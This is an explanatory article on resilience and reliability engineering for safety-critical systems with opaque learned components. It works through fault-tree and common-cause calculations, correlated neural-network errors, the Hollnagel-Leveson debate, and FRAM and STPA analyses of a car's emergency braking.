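# Resilience engineering for opaque learned systems in safety-critical operation

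## What do reliability, safety and resilience mean, and what is an opaque learned system?

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working, and how people keep them working, when something happens that their designers did not foresee. It began in the early 2000s in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, and has since spread to hospitals, shipping and the running of large websites. Reliability engineering is an older field, in which engineers estimate how often things break and try to make breakdowns rarer.

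Some cars now use software that developers train on examples instead of writing line by line. Even the developers cannot fully predict how it will respond to situations outside those examples. Judging whether such a car is fit for streets with pedestrians requires knowledge from several disciplines, but safety engineers and machine-learning researchers often mean different things by "safety", "failure" and "resilience".

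### Faults, errors, failures and hazards

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the standard definitions for computer systems. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error. Suppose a programmer types a wrong conversion factor into the software that controls a train's brakes. This fault lies dormant until the computer runs that line. The computer then holds a wrong figure for the train's speed, which is an error. If a comparison with a second speedometer exposes the error, the system may avoid a failure. Otherwise the train brakes too late, which is a failure. The chain repeats from level to level, since a failure of the braking software is a fault in the train as a whole.

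There is less agreement on what counts as "correct". For Avižienis and colleagues, a system also fails when it meets a specification that described the job badly. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, is stricter. In her book *Engineering a Safer World*, she says that a component that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the outcome. This difference matters for learned software because nobody can write down in full what a pedestrian looks like, so a detector that misses one may not have violated any written requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, avoid this problem by also counting as failures any departures from behaviour that people implicitly expect, which seems the only workable definition for such components.

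A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss in unfavourable surroundings. The *STPA Handbook*, a hazard analysis manual by Leveson and John Thomas, gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Whether a leak kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind, and probably cannot change the city's location, but they can control the release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. By the same reasoning, "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard, while "brake failure" is only one possible cause of it. Analysts who start from brake failure may overlook cases where the brakes work but never receive a command to brake.

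### Why a reliable system can be unsafe

Reliability is the probability that something performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. Leveson's *Safety-III* illustrates the difference with a gun. A gun fired in an empty desert, pointed away from the shooter, works reliably and safely. The same gun is just as reliable in a crowded mall, but firing it there is unsafe.

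Leveson concludes that safety depends on context and reliability does not. That is a little too strong, since the definition of reliability includes operating conditions, and sand in the mechanism would make the gun less reliable. But those conditions cover only what the gun needs in order to work, not who is standing in front of it.

Leveson's example from real engineering is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as legs of that kind normally do. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so they had written the program to shut down the engines on receiving them. The engines stopped too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, and more reliable legs would not have prevented the crash. Leveson calls this a component interaction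 accident.

A system can also be safe but unreliable. A train that halts whenever it loses the signal gives poor service but hurts nobody. Making a system more reliable can also make it less safe. For example, a stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the higher pressure can do more damage.

Leveson asserts that most major accidents happen while the system is operating with high reliability, but gives no count to support this. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that interactions between working parts lie behind many of the worst accidents, but add that current learned components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of failure themselves. A driverless car has both problems, and making its components more reliable does not prevent harmful interactions between them, or vice versa.

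Experts also disagree over whether safety is a matter of probability. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by the frequency and severity of harm, and treats a system as safe once its risk falls below the level that society tolerates. Leveson puts little weight on probabilities and concentrates on designing hazards out. Bloomfield and Rushby note that AI researchers tend to use "safety" for whatever general good behaviour they require of a system, which is broader than either of these uses.

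### Four states and the ways between them

Bloomfield and Rushby classify ways of dealing with faults using a model with four states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. A fault moves the system from OK to error. The system then either returns to OK or fails, and the failure is safe or unsafe depending on its consequences.

Fault avoidance means keeping the system from leaving the OK state, through rigorous design and checking. Fault tolerance means bringing it back from error before the error does harm, as when a flight computer discards the reading of one sensor that disagrees with two others. Failure management means assuming that some errors will get through and trying to make the resulting failures safe. For example, a defective train stops and the railway takes it out of service. Bloomfield and Rushby use "resilience" to mean the return from an unsafe failure to the OK state.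 Their example is a railway that revises its signalling after a train crash.

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers rely first on fault avoidance. They use fault tolerance mainly against hardware faults and keep resilience as a last resort. Fault avoidance requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, and Bloomfield and Rushby judge that nobody can currently have that for a learned component. For systems with learned components, they therefore put more emphasis on fault tolerance, largely through guards, which are separate, usually simpler mechanisms that check a component while it runs and can override it or stop the system. Designers must be able to state what an error would look like so that the guard can check for it.

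In their scheme, resilience suits new technologies where some failures are acceptable and people can learn from them, but not cases where one failure would be irreversible.

### The wider sense of resilience

In resilience engineering, resilience means more than recovery. Hollnagel traces how the definition changed in *Resilience Engineering*. In 2006 it was an organisation's ability to "maintain or regain a dynamically stable state" after a major mishap or under continuous stress, which is fairly close to Bloomfield and Rushby's definition. By 2010 it had become the ability to adjust "prior to, during, or following changes and disturbances", so that required operations can continue under both expected and unexpected conditions.

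David Woods of Ohio State University, the other main founder of the field, emphasises adaptive capacity, a readiness to change plans that must exist before a disruption occurs (Woods, 2018, *Resilience is a Verb*). His example is the space shuttle's controllers, who became skilled at handling anomalies while expecting the next one to be unlike any they had practised.

Suppose a storm is heading for a city with driverless taxis. The operator withdraws cars from low-lying streets beforehand and slows the others once the rain arrives. One car still drives into floodwater, and the operator then changes the rules for the whole fleet. Hollnagel and Woods would call all of this resilience, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would apply the word only to what follows the accident. From here on, "resilience" has the wider meaning, the ability of a system, including its people, to adjust and keep essential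 functions going through expected and unexpected conditions. "Recovery" refers to the narrower meaning.

In the wider sense, resilience is something a system does. The chapter *RAG* in the 2010 book *Resilience Engineering in Practice* accepts that resilience in this sense cannot be measured by counting accidents or incidents. A year without a crash may reflect skilful adjustment, or there may have been few disturbances to adjust to.

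Resilience engineering began as a field at its first symposium, held in the Swedish town of Söderköping, almost certainly in October 2004. Abrahamsson (2013), in *Proceedings of the fourth Resilience Engineering Symposium*, gives the dates as 25 to 29 October 2004. Hollnagel's preface to *Safety-II in Practice* also gives October 2004, as does Evans (2006), in *Resilience Engineering*, a talk to a Royal Aeronautical Society group two years after the event. Woltjer, Johansson and Lundberg (2007), in *Proceedings of the Resilience Engineering Workshop*, give 2005, which is almost certainly a slip. According to Hollnagel's preface, the first known use of the term "resilience engineering" was in a presentation that Woods gave for NASA in 2000, after a series of space exploration accidents.

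The symposium led to *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006), a book of 21 papers edited by Hollnagel, Woods and Leveson. Woltjer and colleagues describe the founding idea as the view that safety emerges from the whole system rather than from the reliability of its components. All three editors shared this view, but Leveson has since become a severe critic of Hollnagel's later contrast between "Safety-I" (as few things as possible go wrong) and "Safety-II" (as many things as possible go right).

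Even sympathetic readers did not agree on what the new word meant. Evans glossed it as robustness to hazards, a reading that Woods went on to reject. Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Engineering*, a review of the field's first twenty years, report the four senses that Woods distinguished in 2015:

- rebound, a return to a stable state
- robustness, the ability to withstand growing stress
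- graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch performance when a surprise comes
- sustained adaptability, the ability to go on adapting as conditions evolve

Woods claimed only the last two for resilience engineering.

### How developers train a component, and what makes it opaque

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that an engineer wrote. Most of those discussed below are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one to recognise pedestrians, developers collect pictures and attach the right answer, or label, to each. They also choose a loss function, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. In its simplest form it is an average over the *n* training pictures:

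L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a picture and yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output with parameter values θ, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the size of the error. A program works out which small change to each parameter would lower L, makes the changes, and repeats this many times, without anyone writing a rule about legs, coats or pushchairs.

The loss rarely reaches zero. The National Academies point out that even a loss of zero would guarantee nothing about performance on new pictures. Mathematical bounds on the loss exist, but they rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

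A learned component is opaque when its developers cannot understand its parameters and intermediate results well enough to predict how it will behave in every case, even though they can print out or record all of them. For instance, they can see that a network extracts useful features from an image but cannot tell where one feature ends and another begins. As the National Academies note, this rules out inspecting a network for gaps in what it has learned, which is roughly what a reviewer does when reading ordinary code for a missing case.

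Operators have long had to deal with a different kind of opacity, in which they cannot see the state of a machine that its designers understood well. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, and 193 people died. The captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them, so he had to assume that someone had closed them.

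Software can produce the same situation. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, in Colombia, wanted to select a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart identified it by the letter R, so one of them typed R into the flight computer. That letter stood for another beacon in the computer's database, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains and crashed. The display did not warn the crew that the first beacon on the list was not the nearest. *Engineering a Safer World* lists several other plausible explanations, from hurried crew procedures to gaps in training, but the missing feedback was a problem that the computer's designers could have explained and fixed.

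So the two kinds of opacity need different remedies. An indicator light or a better display can fix opacity to the operator, because somebody already has the knowledge and only needs to pass it on. When a system is opaque to its designer, nobody has that knowledge. The driver of a car with learned software may face both kinds at once.

### Who is driving, and where

The usual scale for automated driving comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. The National Academies describe its six levels roughly as follows.

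| Level | What the automation does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving; at most basic aids such as anti-lock brakes | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed under specific conditions | Stays engaged, ready to take control |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | May disengage, but must step in on request |
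| 4 | Does all the driving within a predefined domain | Nothing, inside that domain |
| 5 | Does all the driving in all conditions | Nothing |

"Driver assistance" below means automation that steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and stay ready to take over. This is Level 2, although the scale uses the label "driver assistance" for Level 1. A "driverless system" drives without a human ready to take over, as at Level 4. Level 3 fits neither term. The levels describe how driving is divided between the human and the automation, not how well it is done, so a Level 4 car may well drive worse than a Level 2 car with an attentive person at the wheel.

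The "predefined domain" of Level 4 is the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a system is designed to operate. It might be dry freeways by day or a set of mapped city streets. Engineers can write this domain down and check a route against it. The training data have no comparable boundary. Any two camera images differ in so many pixels that it is hard to define which situations the data cover, and it is difficult to determine with current methods whether a new image falls among them. A car can therefore be well inside its operational design domain, on a dry street at noon, and still encounter something its training never covered.

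## How does resilience engineering differ from reliability engineering?

Reliability engineers list a system's parts and work out how each could fail, how often, and with what consequences. Resilience engineers study how people at work keep the system going when that list turns out to be incomplete. The two approaches lead to different spending. An airline buys a second sensor in case the first fails, but to prepare for surprises it gives its crews time to practise for situations that no manual covers.

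### Failure modes, fault trees and redundancy

The simplest tool of reliability engineering is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace each failure's effect on the whole system. For a car's distance sensor, they might list "no signal" and "signal stuck at the last value". The stuck signal is probably worse because the computer may not detect it, so they might add a check that the reading changes while the car moves.

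FMEA mostly treats failures one at a time. Fault tree analysis handles combinations, and it works in the opposite direction, from the unwanted event back to the basic events that could produce it. The analyst joins these events with logic gates. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires only one. Boolean algebra then reduces the tree to its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the unwanted event. A cut set with only one member is a weak point. Engineers usually address it by adding redundancy, a second part that does the same job, so that two things have to fail instead of one.

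These methods spread largely because of accidents. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency lost interest in quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation gave a very low chance of mission success. It relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the space shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic methods after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote its main manual, the *Fault Tree Handbook*, for the US regulator. Ruijters and Stoelinga's later survey of fault tree analysis covered more than 150 papers, with uses ranging from power plants to web shops.

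### Two sensors and a shared cause

Suppose a car has two distance sensors and can drive safely with either. Each fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so the probability *p* that a given sensor fails in a given hour is 10⁻⁴. The unwanted event, "no distance reading", sits above an AND gate. If the two sensors fail independently, then

P(both fail) = p² = 10⁻⁸

or one in 100 million per hour. This assumes that someone notices a dead sensor and replaces it within the hour. Otherwise it may sit there until the other one fails too.

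Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both, such as a shared power cable or a layer of slush on the bumper. This is a common-cause failure. The simplest way to calculate its effect is the beta-factor model, one of several that PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, a help page for reliability software, lists. An OR gate replaces each sensor's basic event, because sensor A stops working if it fails alone (A) or if the shared cause strikes (C), and likewise for sensor B. The tree then simplifies:

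(A or C) and (B or C) = C or (A and B)

The shared cause has become a cut set on its own. With β = 0.05 for the shared fraction,

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.000005 + 0.000000009

which is about 5 in a million, some 500 times worse than before. In a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, independent failures would leave some car without both sensors about once in 27 years. With the shared cause it would happen about every 20 days. A third sensor on the same cable would hardly change this, but a separate cable might. The weak number in such calculations is usually β, since joint failures are too rare for engineers to count many of them.

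### Why two learned detectors tend to fail together

Suppose the car also has two neural networks that look for pedestrians. Hardware often wears out at unpredictable moments, so two sensors with nothing in common seldom fail in the same hour. A network instead gives wrong answers on certain kinds of pictures, and both networks see those pictures at the same moment. Like the shared cable, a gap common to both training sets can make both networks fail together. For example, if neither set contained many people in wheelchairs at dusk, both networks may miss the same person.

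Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in a paper on redundancy in AI perception, derived the matching formula. If each network errs with a small probability *p*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both err) ≈ ρp + p²

With ρ = 0.05 and p = 10⁻⁴, this again gives 5 in a million. Among pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or pictures of everyday objects, those trained on the same pictures had a measured ρ of 0.71 to 0.74. Separate training pictures lowered ρ to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for objects, but also made the networks less accurate. A different architecture or different starting values made almost no difference. At ρ = 0.6, adding a second network removes only about 40% of a single network's errors.

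The correlation was close to 1 on the pictures where the two networks were most confident, and between 0.23 and 0.45 where they were least confident. A car that slows down whenever its two detectors disagree would therefore get no warning when both are confident and wrong.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried giving each network a different view of the same three-dimensional digit, as a crude stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation further, but not nearly enough to treat the errors as independent. A special training objective could bring the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. They add that proving a very low correlation would take about as much test data as testing the whole system directly. These results come from toy datasets with high error rates, and a camera and a laser scanner differ more than two views of a digit do, so the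 numbers may not carry over to real cars. They still show that engineers cannot assume independence.

Some kinds of diversity help more than others. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) compared several types of model on the same everyday pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type suited to images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other types of model. Li, Sarna and Lin expect correlations to grow as more companies adapt the same foundation models, which are large networks that someone else has trained.

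Similarly, on one dataset in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend. If this trend also holds for pedestrian detectors, which neither study tested, a second detector will add less protection as detectors improve.

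### Safety-I and Safety-II

A fault tree contains only the events its analysts thought of. *From protection to resilience* (Hollnagel, 2008) argues that such methods suit only "tractable" systems, meaning those that people understand and can describe without too much detail before the system changes. Hollnagel thought that most industrial systems of interest no longer meet these conditions. Their written procedures therefore have gaps that workers must fill.

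*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) criticises Safety-I, the view that safety means as few things as possible going wrong. In its account, Safety-I assumes that people can understand a system by taking it apart, and that each part either works or fails, which it calls bimodality. The paper accepts bimodality for technical components but rejects it for people and organisations. A nurse, for example, may do the same task slightly differently every day without ever failing at it.

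Learned components do not fit neatly on the technical side of this division. The same undamaged network can detect one pedestrian and miss the next, so neither "working" nor "failed" describes it well. Its developers also understand only part of how it works, which makes it intractable by Hollnagel's criteria. Although he did not have such machines in mind, his criticism of fault trees therefore applies to them as well as to organisations.

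Hollnagel and colleagues also distinguish work-as-imagined, which is what managers and procedure writers think happens, from work-as-done, which is what actually happens. In their hospital examples, a guideline for headache or asthma can run to fifty pages, and some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force. A doctor who followed all of this for every patient would have almost no time to treat anyone, so staff choose what matters, take shortcuts and improvise. This usually works, but occasionally several adjustments combine badly. They argue that because the same variability produces both good and bad outcomes, a manager who tries to eliminate it will also lose some of the good ones.

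In Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, so its proponents advise studying events because they are frequent, even if they are not severe. If one task in 10,000 goes wrong, accident investigators learn from that one and ignore the other 9,999. Safety-II proponents want safety staff to leave their desks and watch ordinary work, using methods such as FRAM, which maps how variations in different tasks affect each other.

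Hollnagel and colleagues would keep the older methods. They accept that most adverse events are still simple enough for Safety-I, and that workers need to adjust less in well-engineered industries such as aviation. Airlines can cancel flights in bad weather, whereas an emergency department cannot send its patients away. A driverless taxi company is in between. It can keep its cars in the depot during a storm, but a car already in traffic has to handle whatever happens.

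### Woods and the edge of the envelope

Woods is more interested in what happens at a system's limits than in its ordinary operation. His *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015) separates the four meanings of resilience already listed, which a power line in a stormy region can illustrate. Stronger poles make the line more robust, and repair crews with spare poles help it rebound. If a storm exceeds anything in the plans, the company shows graceful extensibility by borrowing generators and deciding which customers need power most. The company shows sustained adaptability if it can still reorganise itself decades later, when both the storms and the customers have changed.

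Different kinds of resilience can conflict. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* gives the example of composite power poles, which are tougher than wooden ones but cost more and make it harder to rebound. If a company asks only for "more resilience", it is therefore unclear which kind it wants to pay for.

Reliability engineers would recognise robustness and much of rebound as part of their own field. Woods wants to keep robustness separate from resilience because any system, however robust, can face events it cannot withstand. Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, calls a system brittle if its performance collapses when events push it past its limits. An emergency department that brings in extra staff and changes its priorities after a mass-casualty event is stretching rather than collapsing. In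 his view, the events that challenge these limits fall outside the model, so better probabilities for events already in a fault tree would not help. He also warns that people tend to be overconfident about where the limits are.

Woods points to companies that run large websites. They "embrace" small failures, even at busy times, because each one gives staff practice in spotting anomalies and coordinating a response. Afterwards they review what happened without blaming anyone. However, this way of learning is practical for them because a website that goes down can usually be restored.

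### Leveson's objections

Leveson shares the goal of resilience but thinks Safety-II is a bad way to reach it. She calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" in her 2020 paper and develops the case in a later paper on health care.

Leveson's most basic complaint is that Safety-I is a straw man. She writes that in forty years she has never seen an industry that works the way Hollnagel describes. She points out that hospitals, for example, do not wait for patients to catch infections before they start sterilising things. Engineers also normally use FMEA and fault trees before anything has gone wrong, which supports her point. But Hollnagel and colleagues do include the search for hazards in Safety-I, and object that it looks only for ways to fail. Herrera and colleagues also write that health care has traditionally been reactive, with a lot of reporting and blame. So "Safety-I" seems to describe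 aerospace engineering poorly and some hospitals better. Leveson also accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety, which is about injuries to workers, with the safety of engineered products, and this may explain some of the disagreement.

Leveson also finds Safety-II's definition of safety, that "things go right," too vague to engineer. A chemical plant may meet its daily production quota and release toxic chemicals on the same day, and the definition does not tell anyone what to change. This objection seems correct. A driverless taxi company could double its number of punctual trips while its cars pass closer and closer to cyclists. To notice the problem, the company would have to name the hazard, which is what Leveson recommends. Safety-II makes more sense as advice on where to look for information than as a definition of safety.

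Leveson's third argument is that success makes people overconfident. If someone skips a step and nothing bad happens, they conclude that the step was unnecessary, although the risk hasn't changed. Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that staff used hundreds of times before a design flaw, together with a gradual change in how its operator worked, gave a patient a massive overdose. People often discover the limit of safe operation only by crossing it, and sometimes they don't notice it even then.

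Hollnagel and colleagues anticipate part of this by telling managers to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure" and to guard against confirmation bias. They also do not propose counting uneventful days. An observer who watches how people really work may notice a missing step before it hurts anyone, but must know the hazards well enough to tell a dangerous shortcut from a harmless one.

One of Leveson's own cases suggests that studying normal work can be valuable. A nurse did not give a patient a drug needed before surgery. Investigators found that the nurse had never given it in similar cases, and that this had never caused harm. But this operation was a new type that required the drug, and nobody had told the nurse, because each person involved thought someone else was responsible. Three such incidents happened before anyone investigated with Leveson's methods. The explanation depended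 on knowing what usually happened, yet Leveson writes in the same paper that she cannot imagine why investigators would spend time on how things usually go right.

### Safety-III and the limits of design

Leveson's alternative, Safety-III, treats safety as a control problem. In this view, accidents happen because the system, including its managers and regulators, did not control a hazard. Investigators should therefore ask why the controls did not work rather than trace a chain of events back to a single "root cause". Designers use a hazard analysis method called STPA to look for missing or inadequate controls in advance. Leveson describes the approach as an extension of what the aerospace and defence industries have done for about 70 years.

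Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it rarer, and only then limit the damage. Leveson's example is hospital tubing. If the tubes for oxygen, medicines and liquid food all have the same connector, sooner or later someone will join the wrong two. Connectors that do not fit each other remove the hazard, though they cost more than universal ones. Requiring staff to check the tubes makes wrong connections less common, and a way to spot and reverse them may prevent harm. Leveson would usually combine prevention with a way to reverse the mistake.

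People have an important place in Safety-III, but Leveson insists that they can only be as resilient as the design allows. They need to know that something is wrong, get accurate information about the state of the system in time to use it, and have some means of intervening. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost their instruments and much of their ability to control the reactors. They were highly trained and tried to respond, but the design left them little they could do.

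The main reply to Leveson's critique, which Hollnagel had already made in 2008, before the critique appeared, is that design is always incomplete. No designer can describe every situation, so someone will have to adapt, and it is better to prepare for this than to treat it as a defect. But Hollnagel also wrote that "safety by design" is a requirement for the technical parts of a system. Leveson says that no engineer she has met believes designers can foresee everything, and she accepts that some unforeseen events will defeat any design. Their positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. They still disagree, mostly about how well designers can predict how a whole system will behave, and therefore how much they should leave to the people who run it.

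Opaque learned components strengthen Hollnagel's side of this argument because their behaviour is hard to predict. But this does not make human adaptation a good substitute for design, because the people who are supposed to adapt may understand the component even less than its developers do and may have very little time. Relying on adaptation may also be unfair to front-line workers. Herrera and colleagues report a warning from Sidney Dekker, another resilience researcher, that organisations which praise flexibility may end up holding these workers responsible for safety.

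### When a failure cannot be undone

Resilience is the wrong main strategy when a failure cannot be undone. Bloomfield and Rushby made this point about recovery, and it also applies to much of resilience in the wider sense. To adapt, people need a sign of trouble, time to respond and an action that still helps. All three are usually present when a driverless taxi blocks a garage exit. Staff can move the car, apologise and change the map. The company can tolerate some of these failures and learn from them, much as website companies do.

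If a child runs into the road, a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the next second. Company staff cannot respond in that time, and learning from a collision cannot undo it. The protection must already be in the car's speed, brakes, detectors and whatever checks those detectors. Resilience can only reduce how often the car depends on this built-in protection. For example, staff who anticipate trouble can keep cars away from a school at closing time, and staff who monitor near misses can withdraw a bad software version before it kills someone.

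## How are resilience engineering's methods carried out, and do they work?

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes if the driver does not react to something ahead. One such system might use a camera and a neural network to detect pedestrians. The human does all the driving, so this is only Level 0 automation, and the software acts at the last moment. Even so, whether it works on a given evening depends on the weather, the driver's habits and choices that engineers made years earlier.

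Hollnagel developed two of the methods below, FRAM and an assessment of an organisation's "four potentials". STPA comes from Leveson's control theory of safety, and she contrasts it with Safety-II. This section includes STPA because, like FRAM, it can be used to identify accidents in which no part breaks.

### FRAM and ordinary variation

In the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), an analyst describes how an activity normally goes, then looks for ways ordinary variations could combine into an accident. The model consists of functions, which are things a person, organisation or machine has to do. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) describes each function by up to six aspects.

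| Aspect | Meaning | Example for "to detect pedestrians" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A new camera picture |
| Output | The result | The position of each detected pedestrian |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | A calibrated camera |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Computing power |
| Control | What regulates it | The network's trained parameters |
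| Time | Limits on when it happens or how long it takes | A result before the next picture arrives |

Every aspect of a function has to be the output of some other function, and every output has to be used by another function. These matches link the functions, so the analyst does not draw arrows between them. A calibrated camera therefore requires a function "to calibrate the camera", which a garage might perform after replacing the windscreen. The trained parameters require "to train the network", which requires someone to choose and label pictures. As a result, the model grows to include the garage and the developers as well as the car. To stop it growing indefinitely, the analyst can declare some functions to be background, which means assuming that their output stays constant during the event.

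The analyst next asks how each output might vary. In the simpler version, an output can be too early, on time, too late or missing, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. "Acceptable" means that the next function can use the output but has to adjust to it. The analyst then chooses a particular situation and follows the variations from one function to the next. Some variations cancel out, while others reinforce each other, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance.

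Suppose the car is travelling at 50 km/h, and the system normally starts to brake 20 metres before a pedestrian. On a dry road the car then stops within about 11 metres. One autumn evening, several things are slightly different:

- Drizzle blurs the picture, and the network reports the pedestrian 0.3 seconds later than usual.
- The detections flicker, so the tracking software, which waits for several consistent ones, takes another 0.3 seconds.
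- Drivers had complained about needless braking, so engineers made the system less sensitive last year, which costs 0.2 seconds.
- The wet road lengthens the braking distance to about 14 metres.
- The driver has come to rely on the system and is looking at the navigation screen.

Any one of these alone would leave enough room to stop. Together, the delays use up 11 of the 20 metres, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. No part has broken, so a fault tree made up of component failures would not include this accident. An engineer could find it by adding up the delays, but would first need a reason to include customer complaints and wet roads in the same calculation. A FRAM model gives that reason because it links the two through the functions they affect.

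The arithmetic is not part of FRAM. Hollnagel describes the method as more qualitative than quantitative, since there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. In the final step, the analyst recommends ways to monitor or dampen the variations. In this example, the manufacturer might repeat its wet-weather tests whenever it changes the sensitivity.

By default, FRAM analysts assume that technology is stable, that people vary quickly and widely, and that organisations vary widely but slowly. Hollnagel allows exceptions and notes that software can be so complicated that nobody really knows how it works. A learned detector is such an exception, so analysts should not treat it as a background function.

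An analyst can trace the consequences of an opaque network's occasional late detections without knowing why they happen, because what matters in the model is how the output varies. Finding the causes is harder. A nurse who skips a check can usually explain that the ward was short of staff, and the analyst can then guess when it will happen again. Developers may be unable to say why their network detected one person in a grey coat at once and another half a second later. They can measure that dusk and rain make late detections more common, but conditions they have not thought to measure may also matter. The recommendations then have to focus on what happens after detection, or on driving more slowly.

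A learned detector also makes it harder for people to adapt. According to Hollnagel, people's adjustments in a stable workplace gradually come to match each other. A driver might likewise learn that the car brakes late in the rain, but a software update can suddenly change when it brakes, and the driver may not notice.

### STPA and unsafe control

An STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from the losses that the analysts want to prevent, in this case death and injury. They then name the hazards, which for emergency braking might be:

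- H1: the car does not keep a safe distance from pedestrians.
- H2: the car slows so abruptly that the traffic behind cannot avoid it.

Turning each hazard around gives a constraint, such as "the car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians".

The analysts next draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller sends commands, called control actions, and receives feedback. It also has a control algorithm, the rules it uses to choose commands, and a process model, its information about the thing it controls. In the example, the manufacturer controls the braking software through updates and settings. The driver and the software both control the brakes. The software gets its feedback from the detector and the wheel sensors. Sometimes the diagram alone is enough to reveal a flaw, such as the lack of any warning to the driver when low sun has blinded the camera.

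The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. The *STPA Handbook* lists four ways, shown here for the software's command to brake.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | No braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver is not braking | H1 |
| The software gives it | Full braking on a clear road with a lorry close behind | H2 |
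| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking begins too late to stop before the pedestrian | H1 |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The brakes release while the car is still rolling towards the pedestrian | H1 |

Each entry describes the real situation, not the software's information about it. Analysts must include an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists, so they can't leave out the first row on the grounds that the driver would brake anyway.

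Finally, the analysts work out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. In the last row, for example, the computer might lose power. The control algorithm might release the brakes as soon as the detector reports a clear road. The process model might be wrong because the pedestrian has fallen over and the network, trained mostly on upright people, no longer detects them. The driver might touch the accelerator in fright, which the software treats as an instruction to stop braking. The analysts also look for cases where the software gives the right command but the brakes do not carry it out.

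A fault tree would probably include the power loss and the faulty brakes. It could also include the other causes, but the STPA steps prompt the analyst to look for them. Thomas argues in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* that fault tree analysis overlooks causes such as flawed requirements. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, which Thomas (2024) uses in teaching STPA to illustrate a wrong process model.

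Writing scenarios takes skill. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, to help new practitioners who may get stuck and to let reviewers check for gaps.

A learned detector makes this step harder. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to finish every scenario involving bad feedback by explaining why it is bad. In its main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes do not come on after landing because the computer has not received a touchdown signal. Possible reasons include wheels sliding on a wet runway, slow filtering of the speed signal, a crosswind landing and a broken sensor. For the pedestrian detector, analysts can list dusk, umbrellas, wheelchairs and falls, but they cannot tell how much the list is missing. The handbook calls its four categories of unsafe command "provably complete", but that claim does not cover the situations in which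 a command is unsafe or the causes of unsafe commands.

Analysts can partly avoid the problem by writing constraints that do not depend on the cause. For example, the constraint "once emergency braking has begun, the software must not release the brakes until the car has stopped, unless the driver overrides it" covers the fallen pedestrian and every other reason for losing sight of someone during braking. Under this constraint, however, a false detection brings the car to a complete stop, perhaps with a lorry behind it, which is hazard H2.

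The analysts can also extend the control structure to include the developers. Releasing an update is a control action, and it is unsafe if the new version misses pedestrians that the old one detected. They can then ask what test results the developers see before a release, even though nobody can explain the network.

### Assessing the four potentials

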